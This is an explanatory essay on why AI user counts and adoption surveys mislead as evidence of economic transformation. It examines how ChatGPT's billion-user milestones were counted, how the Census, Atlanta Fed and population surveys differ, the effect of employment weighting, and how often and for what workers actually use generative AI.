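# Why user adoption counts mislead as evidence of AI's transformative impact

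## The inference from user numbers to economic transformation

User adoption counts track how many people or firms use a technology. For artificial intelligence (AI), they come mainly from companies, which report how many accounts used a product in a given week, and from surveys, which ask people whether they have used one. The counts drew wide attention after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT and its competitors are forms of generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code. More than a billion people now use such chatbots, though the exact number is disputed. In the United States, self-reported use for work or private purposes reached 62 percent in May 2026, according to *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated collection of adoption surveys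 from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

Company executives, economists and government advisers often cite growth in user numbers as a sign that AI is about to change the economy on a large scale. The inference has some merit, but a user count only measures how many people used the product at least once in some period. How much more the economy produces as a result depends on what those people used it for, how long they used it, and how their employers responded.

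### The argument from fast adoption

The strongest version of this inference is roughly as follows. Generative AI reached a large share of the population sooner after its launch than the personal computer or the internet did, and almost all use has been voluntary. People abandon tools that waste their time, but chatbot users have tended to return more often and with more kinds of work. If hundreds of millions of people choose a tool, keep using it and in growing numbers pay for it, they are probably getting something from it. Much of this use is for paid work, so the benefit should appear in economic output, and because uptake was fast, it should appear soon.

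The speed is well documented. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ran national surveys modelled on the US government's monthly labour survey, which had asked similar questions about computers and the internet. By late 2024, 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, a faster start than for either earlier technology. At work, the lead over the internet depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, workplace use has only kept level with the internet's, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026). Evidence also supports the claim about deepening use. OpenAI reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people on its individual plans use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, over time.

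The Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs* (2024), an interview with the economist David Deming about an early round of the surveys, says the speed of public uptake "is widely thought to predict its economic impact." Deming was more careful, saying he could not be certain but that generative AI looked likely to matter on the scale of the personal computer. Others have treated the speed as stronger evidence. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI company Anthropic in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, said rapid adoption "reflects how useful this technology already is." In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a television host that he worried about the rate of change in the world, and gave as his evidence that "No other technology has ever been adopted by the world this fast" (Fortune, 2025). A month later, the White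 House's Council of Economic Advisers included rising adoption, alongside investment and model performance, among the "economic barometers for the AI revolution" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The council reasoned, sensibly, that productivity statistics lag, so forecasters need an earlier indicator.

Most of these people do not hold the crude version of the argument. Appel and colleagues say a few paragraphs later that firms need time to restructure before a new technology pays off. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concludes in its 2025 analysis *After the ChatGPT Moment* that AI has spread faster than almost all technologies in history, but warns that what happens next may depend on massive complementary investment and reorganization.

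The inference assumes that people do not adopt useless tools. That is true, but how much adoption reveals about a tool's value depends on what people give up to use it. A family that bought a personal computer in the 1980s paid a lot of money, so the purchase showed that they expected a lot from it. Someone who types a question into a free chatbot, on a phone they already own, shows only that they expected the answer to be worth a minute or so. Deming explained the fast uptake by noting that generative AI builds on computers and internet connections people already had at home. Fast adoption is therefore evidence both that the tools are useful and that they were easy to start using, and user counts alone cannot separate the two. Spending is better evidence, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by forecasters who expect very rapid change, argues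 that users' willingness to pay has also been growing quickly by historical standards.

### Adoption, diffusion and productivity

Inferring economic transformation from user numbers confuses two things that economists distinguish fairly precisely. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology at all. *Diffusion* is the wider process by which a technology spreads through an economy and becomes part of how people work. An office worker can adopt a chatbot in an afternoon, but diffusion includes all the changes that her firm, its customers and its regulators then have to make.

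The *extensive margin* of use is how many people or firms use a technology, and the *intensive margin* is how much each of them uses it, in hours, tasks or spending. User counts measure only the extensive margin, which can be high while the intensive margin is low. In surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab collects, nearly 90 percent of generative AI users report using the tools every week, but only about a quarter use them every day.

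*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and economists read it as a rough measure of efficiency and technical progress. When a firm raises output per hour by buying every clerk an expensive machine, labour productivity rises, but some of the rise comes from each clerk having more equipment, and total factor productivity leaves that part out. The distinction matters for AI because the technology needs a great deal of capital in the form of chips and data centres.

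A *general purpose technology* is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) says that AI is probably one too, and that the full effects of such technologies have taken time and required broad reorganization. Classifying AI this way is therefore a reason to expect large effects eventually, and equally a reason to doubt that they will quickly follow the first wave of users.

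### Wide use, ordinary gains and transformation

Three different outcomes go by the name of "economic impact", and much of the confusion about user numbers comes from sliding between them.

AI is widely used, which means only that its extensive margin, the number of people using it, is large. An ordinary productivity gain is a separate matter. It would raise annual growth by some tenths of a percentage point for a decade or so. That would make a country noticeably richer, and most governments would be delighted with it, but people would still be living in recognizably the same economy.

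Calling AI *transformative* is a much stronger claim than saying that many people use it. The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which needed a name for the kind of future system it wanted to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution." Open Philanthropy later explained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something milder, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was common and sounded similar. Karnofsky's comparison is with the actual Industrial Revolution, after which economies that had grown very slowly for centuries began to grow many times faster. The definition refers only to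 consequences, so an AI system with a billion users may or may not meet it.

Forecasts collected by the Council of Economic Advisers show how far apart these outcomes are. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years, or about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Goldman Sachs estimated 7 percent worldwide over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. Aldasoro and colleagues, in a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimated 20 to 45 percent for the United States, or roughly two to four extra points of growth a year. In Robin Hanson's 2001 model of an economy where machines can do every human task, output grows by 45 percent *a year*. For comparison, the Council cites a 2010 estimate that the information technology revolution raised US output by about 14 percent in total.

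A forecaster who knows only that 62 percent of Americans use generative AI has little basis for choosing among these forecasts. That figure makes it very unlikely that AI will remain a niche product, but hardly any of the forecasts assumed that it would. The step from ordinary gains to Hanson's world depends on what AI systems can do without people, and counting the people who use them is a poor way to find that out.

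### The chain from a user to a transformed economy

For the inference to work, each of the following has to lead to the next.

1. Counted user: somebody opens the product at least once in the period, and a company or survey records it.
2. Hours of use: the person uses it enough to matter. One recipe request a week and six hours of programming a day add the same amount to the count.
3. Tasks helped: some of those hours go to productive tasks, and to ones that the tool handles well.
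4. Time saved: the help is worth more than the time that the person spends on writing instructions, checking answers and fixing mistakes.
5. Extra output: the worker or the employer turns the spare time into more or better goods and services. It can also vanish into slack.
6. Reorganized firm: the firm changes its roles, procedures and data, so that faster work in one department does not just pile up in front of the next.
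7. National productivity: enough firms do this, in large enough parts of the economy, to raise output per hour for the whole country.
8. Transformation: the gains keep compounding until they bear comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

Losses at each step between adoption and economic transformation multiply. If half of users do something relevant to their work, and half the time they save becomes output, three quarters of the effect is lost before any firm has reorganized. The early steps can shrink a headline figure drastically. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide talk for the World Bank, Narayanan contrasted the finding that about 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI in 2024 with an estimate from the same research that the tools took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

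The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance. Its essay points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that one short chatbot session could shape a government's tariff policy. The objection shows that a link between user numbers and economic transformation can magnify an effect as well as shrink it, so the size of each link needs to be measured. But it doesn't make user counts better evidence, because they are an even less direct measure of such effects than hours are.

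### Why the links run at different speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the best-known account of why the early steps can get ahead of the later ones. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 15 April 2025, argues that transformative economic effects will take decades because AI methods, applications and adoption each move on their own timescale. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word here, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their scheme, adapted from the older theory of how innovations spread, has four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan's slides, which label the last two "early adoption" and "adaptation", list an example, a measure and the limits on speed for each stage.

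| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (new methods and capabilities) | Large language models | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowding around the same popular ideas |
| Innovation (products that use the methods) | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without the tool | Last-mile problems; the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
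| Adoption (individuals take up the products) | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Diffusion (organizations and institutions adapt) | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

User counts belong in the third row and economic transformation in the fourth. Diffusion is slow mostly because many people have to change something together, and they still have to when a product is pleasant and free.

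In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the release is little evidence that they use it. For example, almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were released, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Use of this existing capability then jumped because of a product change, when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

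They were harsher about a widely shared chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix. Social networks are of little use until one's friends join, Spotify began as invitation-only, and Netflix required a subscription, so the comparison favors a free tool that is useful on its own from the first day. Threads, a social network, grew about as fast at the start and then proved somewhat disappointing. Two months is also too short for anyone to have reorganized their work. These objections to what the chart measures still hold, but the further claim that growth had slowed sharply within a year was weaker, because growth picked up again. Epoch AI's figures show ChatGPT going from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025.

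The AI Futures Project rejects the view that AI will diffuse slowly. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, such as hospitals buying prediction software, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Language models are general enough, and similar enough to a human assistant, that doctors and lawyers began using them without waiting for their institutions. Some forecasters go further and expect advanced systems to adapt to each organization and solve the problems of their own deployment. User numbers bear a little on this disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, grants that the unprecedented uptake may mean lower barriers than history would suggest. It also gives the sceptics' preferred benchmark as "deep economic integration, not user sign-ups." Doctors consulting a chatbot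 on their own initiative are good evidence that the barriers to adoption have fallen, but the forecast of transformation depends on whether the hospital's staffing, billing and liability rules will change as easily.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab prefaces its adoption figures with a warning that wide adoption is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for broader economic impact. If the warning is right, a billion users would not prove that transformation is coming, and a count that stopped growing would not be grounds for reassurance. Both claims can be tested. If adoption is not sufficient, some technologies and firms should have many users but little measurable gain. If it is not necessary, a few heavy users or automated systems should be able to move the economy while the count stays flat. The AI Futures Project expects something close to this, naming the AI laboratories, the government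 and the military as the adopters that matter most.

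## What user counts and adoption surveys measure

User counts and adoption surveys record that somebody used a product, which is the first step toward a transformed economy. Even these figures vary widely. ChatGPT reached a billion users on several different dates in 2026, depending on who counted and how, and estimates of AI use in American workplaces at the end of 2025 ran from 18 to 78 percent. The figures differ mainly because they measure different things, and hardly any of the variation comes from made-up numbers. News stories often leave out the words that would tell a reader what each figure measures.

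### How a company counts its users

OpenAI usually reports weekly active users, meaning users who opened or used ChatGPT at least once in a seven-day period. It counts accounts and browsers rather than people. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), a footnote in a September 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academic researchers explains that OpenAI identifies logged-in users by their login credentials and everyone else by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the visitor's browser. A person with a work account and a private account therefore counts as two users. So does someone who, without logging in, opens ChatGPT on a phone and later on a laptop, or clears their cookies midweek and comes back.

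The researchers acknowledged that the count of ChatGPT users can exceed the number of distinct people. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, summarized this as the measurements being "slightly off". He also reported that OpenAI described its 700 million weekly users at the time as nearly 10 percent of the world's adults, which treats accounts as people. The count can also be too low, as when a couple shares one account. Radar Digital found no proof that OpenAI had manipulated its numbers, but also no reliable public estimate of how many individuals the latest figure of 1.2 billion represents. It is also not clear when OpenAI began to include visitors who do not log in. Including them would raise the count, and therefore the apparent growth rate, even if no new people had started using ChatGPT.

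The length of the counting period also makes a large difference. Someone who asks a chatbot one question every three weeks appears in every monthly count but in only about a third of weekly counts. OpenAI reports weekly figures while Google and Meta report monthly ones, so ChatGPT's count is the strictest of the three. Each company also decides what "active" means. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, which compares AI assistants with social networks, warns that Facebook's figures before 2012 and Instagram's early ones counted loosely defined "active users" or simply registrations. SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X, reported 117 million monthly users for Grok in the filing for its share sale without explaining how it counts use inside X.

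Counting people who use an assistant inside another product is probably the largest source of confusion. Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after its launch, less than half the time ChatGPT took to reach a billion weekly ones. Meta had put it inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people already used. Google's Gemini, which had the help of Android phones, took about 41 months. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly Gemini users, while Sensor Tower, a market research firm that applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. Both numbers could be right, since Google may count people who come across Gemini in places that Sensor Tower does not measure. But adoption is supposed to involve a decision, and people who come across an assistant in an app they open every day have not made much of one.

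Office software raises the same problem. *A Questionable A.I. Plateau*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, describes how Microsoft replaced the usual entry page of its Office programs with a box for typing requests to Copilot, its AI assistant. The blogger mostly clicks past it to get to work. Microsoft might count such a person as a Copilot user, depending on its definition. A survey would probably miss them, because people often do not think of a feature in familiar software as AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cautions that self-reports may leave out integrated tools such as autocomplete. AI that users did not choose therefore tends to raise company counts and lower survey results.

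### ChatGPT's billion users

The first 2026 announcement that ChatGPT had a billion users was an estimate by Sensor Tower. Reuters reported it in June in a story that Gulf News carried as *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026). OpenAI followed with its own figures on 31 July in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), an essay by its finance chief, Sarah Friar. The company gave figures again on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an announcement about advertising, and on 8 September in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), also by Friar.

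| Date (2026) | What passed a billion | Period | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Users of the ChatGPT app | Month | Sensor Tower, from outside |
| 31 July | "Active users" of OpenAI's models | Not stated | OpenAI |
| August | Users of ChatGPT | Week | OpenAI |
| 8 September | Users of OpenAI's "products" | Week | OpenAI |

A product's monthly user count can never be lower than its weekly count, because everyone who used it this week also used it this month. ChatGPT could therefore pass a billion monthly users in May and still be short of a billion weekly users on 28 July, when The Information reported that it was nearing that mark, seven months after OpenAI had hoped to reach it. TNW's *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it* stressed that the May figure, from Sensor Tower, is an estimate. It covers only the app, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT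 on the web, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* (2026) pointed out. If the estimate is right, the full monthly audience had presumably passed a billion earlier.

Three days after The Information's report, OpenAI announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users." The two reports are compatible, because Friar's sentence gave no time period and covered more than ChatGPT. An AFP story published by CTV News said the figure included Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks across a user's other applications. Other outlets were less careful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) opened with "more than 1 billion people." The article under TNW's headline *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) said that OpenAI was only about to reach the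 goal.

OpenAI later dated the weekly milestone for ChatGPT alone to August. The News in Data found reports dating it anywhere from 6 August to a mid-month snapshot that OpenAI confirmed in September, so the company's figure has no firm date. By late September OpenAI was citing "our collective 1.2B weekly users." On 2 November Adam Fry, who runs its consumer products, applied the same number to ChatGPT. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his statement in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), under a headline about 200 million new users in two months.

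That would be a sharp acceleration, since ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users in February and took until August to add the next 100 million. Growth may well have sped up after that, especially as OpenAI released new models in the autumn. But OpenAI's August and September statements said only "more than" a billion, which could have meant 1.1 billion, and the word "collective" may mean that other products were counted too. A curve fitted through these figures would partly reflect changes in wording.

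OpenAI's detailed statistics do not cover the same users either. *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, samples messages from individual plans and leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably underrepresents business and technical use, the kinds most likely to matter for productivity.

### Three American surveys

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can ask people or firms directly and define the question in advance, but differences between surveys cause other problems. An earlier review by Federal Reserve economists found sixteen surveys of AI use at work, with estimates for mid-2024 ranging from about 5 to 40 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Allen 2026), compared three of the better surveys at the end of 2025.

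| | Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Census Bureau | Bick, Blandin and Deming | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta |
| Who answers | Somebody at the firm | Individual people | Business executives |
| What it asks | Whether the business uses AI in any of its functions | Whether the person uses generative AI for their job | Which of seven kinds of AI the firm uses |
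| Replies | About 20,000 a round | 5,000 to 6,000 | 1,032 |
| Result | 18% of firms | 41% of workers | 78% of workers are at firms that use AI |

Each number in the bottom row is a percentage of something different. The Census figure counts firms, and the population survey counts people who use the tools themselves. The Atlanta survey's 78 percent is the share of workers whose employers use AI anywhere in the business, including workers who never use it themselves. That survey also counts technologies ranging from text generation to robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory with a robot arm and no chatbot still qualifies. For large language models alone, the technology behind chatbots, the figure was 54 percent.

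### How weighting changes the answer

Much of the spread in adoption estimates comes from whether a survey counts every firm once or weights each firm by its number of workers. Suppose an economy has 100 firms and 2,000 workers. Ninety-nine of the firms have ten workers each, and one has 1,010. If 17 of the small firms and the large one use AI, the adoption rate is 18 percent when every firm counts once and 59 percent when firms are weighted by their workers.

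Adoption in the same economy on the same day can be correctly reported as three different rates. In this example, 18 percent of firms use AI. Those firms employ 1,180 of the 2,000 workers, with 170 in the small firms and 1,010 in the large one, so the employment-weighted rate is 59 percent. If half the workers at each of those firms use the tools personally, a survey of individuals would find 590 users, or about 30 percent.

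The two measures also respond differently to change. If the large firm stops using AI, the firm count falls from 18 to 17 percent, while the employment-weighted rate falls from 59 to 8.5 percent. If instead ten more small firms start using it, the firm count rises to 28 percent and the employment-weighted rate rises by five points. OpenAI's count of businesses, which rose from more than two million at the end of July 2026 to 2.5 million in early September, presumably works like the firm count, so a sole trader and a bank would each add one.

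The real American economy is similarly lopsided. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95 percent of firms and employ about 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up under 1 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. Large firms also report the highest rates of AI use. Allen concluded that these differences in what the surveys sample and count are probably the biggest reason for the gap between 18 and 78 percent.

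Later evidence suggests that weighting explains less of the gap than this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports from the bureau's survey for November 2025 to January 2026 that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. The breadth of the Atlanta question accounts for a good deal more, since limiting it to language models lowers the Atlanta figure from 78 percent to 54. That is still well above the Census figure, even though the Census question covers every kind of AI. The rest must come from who answers for each firm, how they understand the question, and which firms reply.

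### The Census Bureau's new question

From September 2023 until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services." The bureau chose this narrow wording to capture significant use and leave out casual experiments. In November 2025 it began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November.

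The November 2025 change in the survey's wording had a large effect. In the year to September 2025, the share of American firms reporting AI use rose by 3.9 percentage points, from a little under 6 percent to a little under 10. By the end of December it was 18 percent. At the earlier pace, the share would have risen by about one point in a quarter, so nearly all of the eight-point jump must come from the new wording. A chart that doesn't mark the change makes it look like a surge in AI adoption.

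The size of the increase varied by industry. The rate in professional services, which includes lawyers, accountants and engineers, rose by 10.6 points, or 47 percent, to about 33 percent. The rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points from under 5 percent, an increase of 159 percent. The difference makes sense if manufacturers use AI mainly in their offices and not on the production line, since the old question asked about production. A law firm's production is writing and analysis, so the old question probably already covered those uses.

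The new question also changed the pattern by firm size. Under the old one, the smallest businesses, with one to four workers, reported using AI at rates similar to those of the largest, which raised hopes that AI was helping tiny firms keep up. Under the new one, use rises more clearly with size. The old wording seems to have missed many uses of AI in large firms' marketing, planning and computing departments.

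The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and this measure has been accurate so far. At the start of 2025 about 9 percent expected to, and by the end of June roughly that share was using it. Around the start of 2026, 22 percent expected to use AI within six months.

### Who replies and what they know

The Census Bureau sends each round of its survey to about 200,000 firms and receives around 20,000 replies. The low response rate matters little if the firms that don't reply use AI about as much as those that do. It would skew the results if firms that answer official forms promptly were also quicker to buy new software, and this can't be checked from the replies alone. The population survey and the Atlanta survey of executives are far smaller, and the Atlanta survey had included its AI questions only once at that point.

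People who do reply may not know the answer. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Even if all of those firms used it, the rate would still be under 30 percent, so this cannot be the main reason for the gap between the Census and Atlanta surveys. Allen thinks that most uninformed respondents sensibly choose "do not know", while the economists who work on the Atlanta survey argue that executives are best placed to report on their firms.

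Surveys by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024 also found a fair amount of AI use that managers or IT departments had not approved or did not know about. Allen doubts that this "shadow AI" still explains much of the difference, given how many executives now report that their firms use AI. That is reasonable for the Atlanta survey, but the Census results look different. In the bureau's working paper, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function, so some respondents evidently know of use that they do not regard as the firm's.

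A comparison with the population survey suggests that Census respondents do not know about some of their workers' AI use at all. Firms that report workers using AI for tasks employ 41 percent of workers, and the population survey finds that 41 percent of workers use generative AI themselves. The first figure should be much higher, because users are spread across firms and have colleagues who do not use AI. The two surveys differ in the workers they cover and the dates they ask about, but probably not by enough to explain the match. Either many Census respondents are unaware of what their staff do, or many individuals report use that is too trivial for a manager to notice. The question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" sets no minimum, so somebody who once asked a chatbot to soften an email can answer yes.

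Social pressure can also distort survey answers. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about leaks of confidential data, so employees had reason to keep quiet about using it. Since then the pressure has reversed, and senior leaders in particular may feel they should have an AI initiative to report. That would raise the adoption figures in surveys of executives, the source of the highest American figure. Allen treats this as a possibility that needs research, and the only evidence offered is indirect. Economists working with the Atlanta data found that executives expect much larger productivity gains from AI than their workers do.

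### Whether use is still growing

In November 2025 The Economist argued that AI adoption at work had stalled. Using Census data still based on the old question, it estimated that the employment-weighted rate had fallen one percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp drop among firms of more than 250 people. The invented economy above shows how sensitive such a rate is to a few large employers. The fall may have been real, since both readings used the same question, but the level was an artefact of that question, and within weeks Census Bureau researchers measured 32 percent.

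The Economist's other evidence was a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in September. If the drop was real, about one in five workplace users stopped using it over the summer. Pixel Envy was sceptical and noticed oddities in the survey. Construction had the fourth-highest rate among industries, at over 40 percent, while data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showed only 29 percent of construction firms paying for AI. One chart showed Gemini ahead of ChatGPT, but the text reported the opposite.

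Other sources, however, show use growing over the same months. In the population survey, workplace use rose by almost ten percentage points in the year to November 2025, and growth in the final quarter was the fastest since the series began. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users at the end of July to 800 million in October, though that total is worldwide and mostly reflects private use.

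Surveys still disagree about whether AI use at work is growing. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of 18 November 2026, Hartley and colleagues again report falling use, while Gallup and Bick, Blandin and Deming find continued increases towards 50 percent. Slow growth is more likely, given the oddities in the Hartley survey. The population survey stood at 41 percent a year earlier, so a rate still approaching 50 percent means that the share of workers using AI has risen by less than ten percentage points since then, while ChatGPT's weekly user count rose by half.

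Executives do not expect AI adoption to speed up much in the next few years. In surveys of seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4 percent of firms on balance expected to move from using no AI to using some within three years. Firms in most of the countries, led by those in the United States, Britain and Germany, forecast a decline in generative AI use but expected to use more of every other kind of AI. The reason is unclear. Some firms may plan to drop tools that disappointed them, and others may expect generative AI to become part of ordinary software, where they would no longer think to report it.

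## How much people use AI, and for what

The number of AI users can grow slowly while each user does much more with the tools, or grow quickly while most users rarely use the tools. In an August 2026 Gallup poll, about 40 percent of American employees who said they used AI in their jobs did so less often than a few times a week.

### Daily use and working hours

Allen reports that 41 percent of American workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for their job in November 2025. Thirty-five percent of workers had used it in the previous week, and 12 percent used it daily. Daily users made up a little under a third of workplace users, the same proportion as a year earlier. More people were using the tools, but the typical user was not using them more often.

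Gallup asks a random sample of employees from its standing panel about their use of AI of any kind. The share using it daily was 8 percent in mid-2025 and 12 percent that autumn, in a survey of more than 22,000 workers that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it at 16 percent in August 2026. Daily use thus grew by a third between autumn 2025 and August 2026, while the share of employees using AI at least a few times a year rose only from nearly half to 53 percent. The total number of users alone would not show this growth in daily use. Daily use is also concentrated in a few industries. In technology, 44 percent of employees use AI every day, compared with 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services, and 8 to 17 percent in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

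Hours are a better measure of how much people use AI, though they are harder to collect. The population survey bases its estimate on workers' reports of how many days they used generative AI in the past week. By the second quarter of 2026, the tools assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours in the United States, up from 4.1 percent when the series began, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Total work hours include those of people who never use AI. If weekly users work average hours, AI assisted about 16 percent of their time, or nearly six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Workers' estimates of the time saved come to 2.2 percent of all work hours.

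Most of the rise in assisted hours comes from new users, although the FRED Blog interprets it as a sign that existing users are relying on AI more heavily. Assisted hours grew by about 54 percent, while the share of workers using generative AI in a given week grew by about 39 percent over roughly the same period, so the increase per user was small. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that average weekly hours among people who use generative AI for work had stayed flat since November 2024. Experienced users could still be using AI more, because each new group of beginners pulls the average down.

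| Use by American workers | Result | Date | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 45% of workers | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues: about 5,000 adults a round, from an online panel weighted to match official labour statistics |
| Used it for work in the past week | 39% of workers | Second quarter 2026 | FRED Blog: the same survey |
| Use any AI in their role every day | 16% of employees | August 2026 | Gallup: web survey of a random sample |
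| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% of all hours | Second quarter 2026 | FRED Blog: the same survey as the first two rows |

Executives report using AI fairly little themselves. Allen notes that in the Atlanta Fed's November 2025 survey, 35 percent said they used it for up to one hour a week, the most common answer, and another 29 percent said one to five hours.

### What people ask ChatGPT

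*How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, is the fullest account of what people do with a chatbot. The researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and July 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. Software removed personal details, and AI models then sorted each message by topic, purpose and whether it concerned work, using the ten messages before it as context. No person read the originals, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

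The work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent a year later, Gizmodo reported. The number of work-related messages more than tripled over that period, but other messages grew about eightfold. People using ChatGPT for work most often wanted help with writing, which made up 40 percent of work messages in June 2025. Usually they asked it to edit, criticize or translate a text they already had.

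Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, or about 26 each. If 27 percent were for work, the average user sent about seven work messages a week, a little more than one per working day. Across all users, that is still nearly five billion work messages a week.

The study left out employers' accounts, so it understates work use. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because many people use private accounts for work. In a poll of American adults for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 36 percent of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18 percent said their job gave them access to a chatbot, and another 18 percent were unsure. The classifier could also confuse work use with personal use, because a request to shorten a paragraph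 may not reveal whether it comes from a personal letter or a business document.

Work's share of ChatGPT use on consumer accounts kept falling until at least December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that the balance between work and personal use continued "in line with past trends" in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI added that Codex, which these data exclude, was probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Some of the decline is therefore probably work moving to a different product.

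### Whether users go deeper over time

OpenAI reported in June 2026 that, six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than in their first month and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company sampled 0.1 percent of the accounts created between mid-October 2025 and 1 May 2026, followed them until the end of May, and sorted their messages into 53 kinds of task. Only accounts opened before December could have reached six months by then, so the six-month result comes from people who joined within about six weeks of each other. The task count is also cumulative, so it can never fall. Someone who made one picture in November still counts as having used that feature in May. The increase in messages is better evidence because it compares the same people's recent activity with their first 28 days.

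Average use across all users has risen less. Epoch AI found that people spent 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app in November 2025, about 6 percent more than in March. Time in Google's Gemini app more than doubled over the same months, from a low base to 11 minutes. The two findings about ChatGPT are compatible if people use it more the longer they stay, while newcomers keep the average down.

People use ChatGPT differently at work than outside it. OpenAI (2026) divides messages into "asking", where the person wants information or advice, "doing", where they want ChatGPT to perform a task, and "expressing", where they want neither. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, where "asking" is the largest category. The fastest-growing use worldwide in 2026 was multimedia, such as making and analysing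 images, which reached 7.8 percent of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April. Growth of that kind raises every measure of engagement but probably does little for productivity.

### Wide use, shallow use

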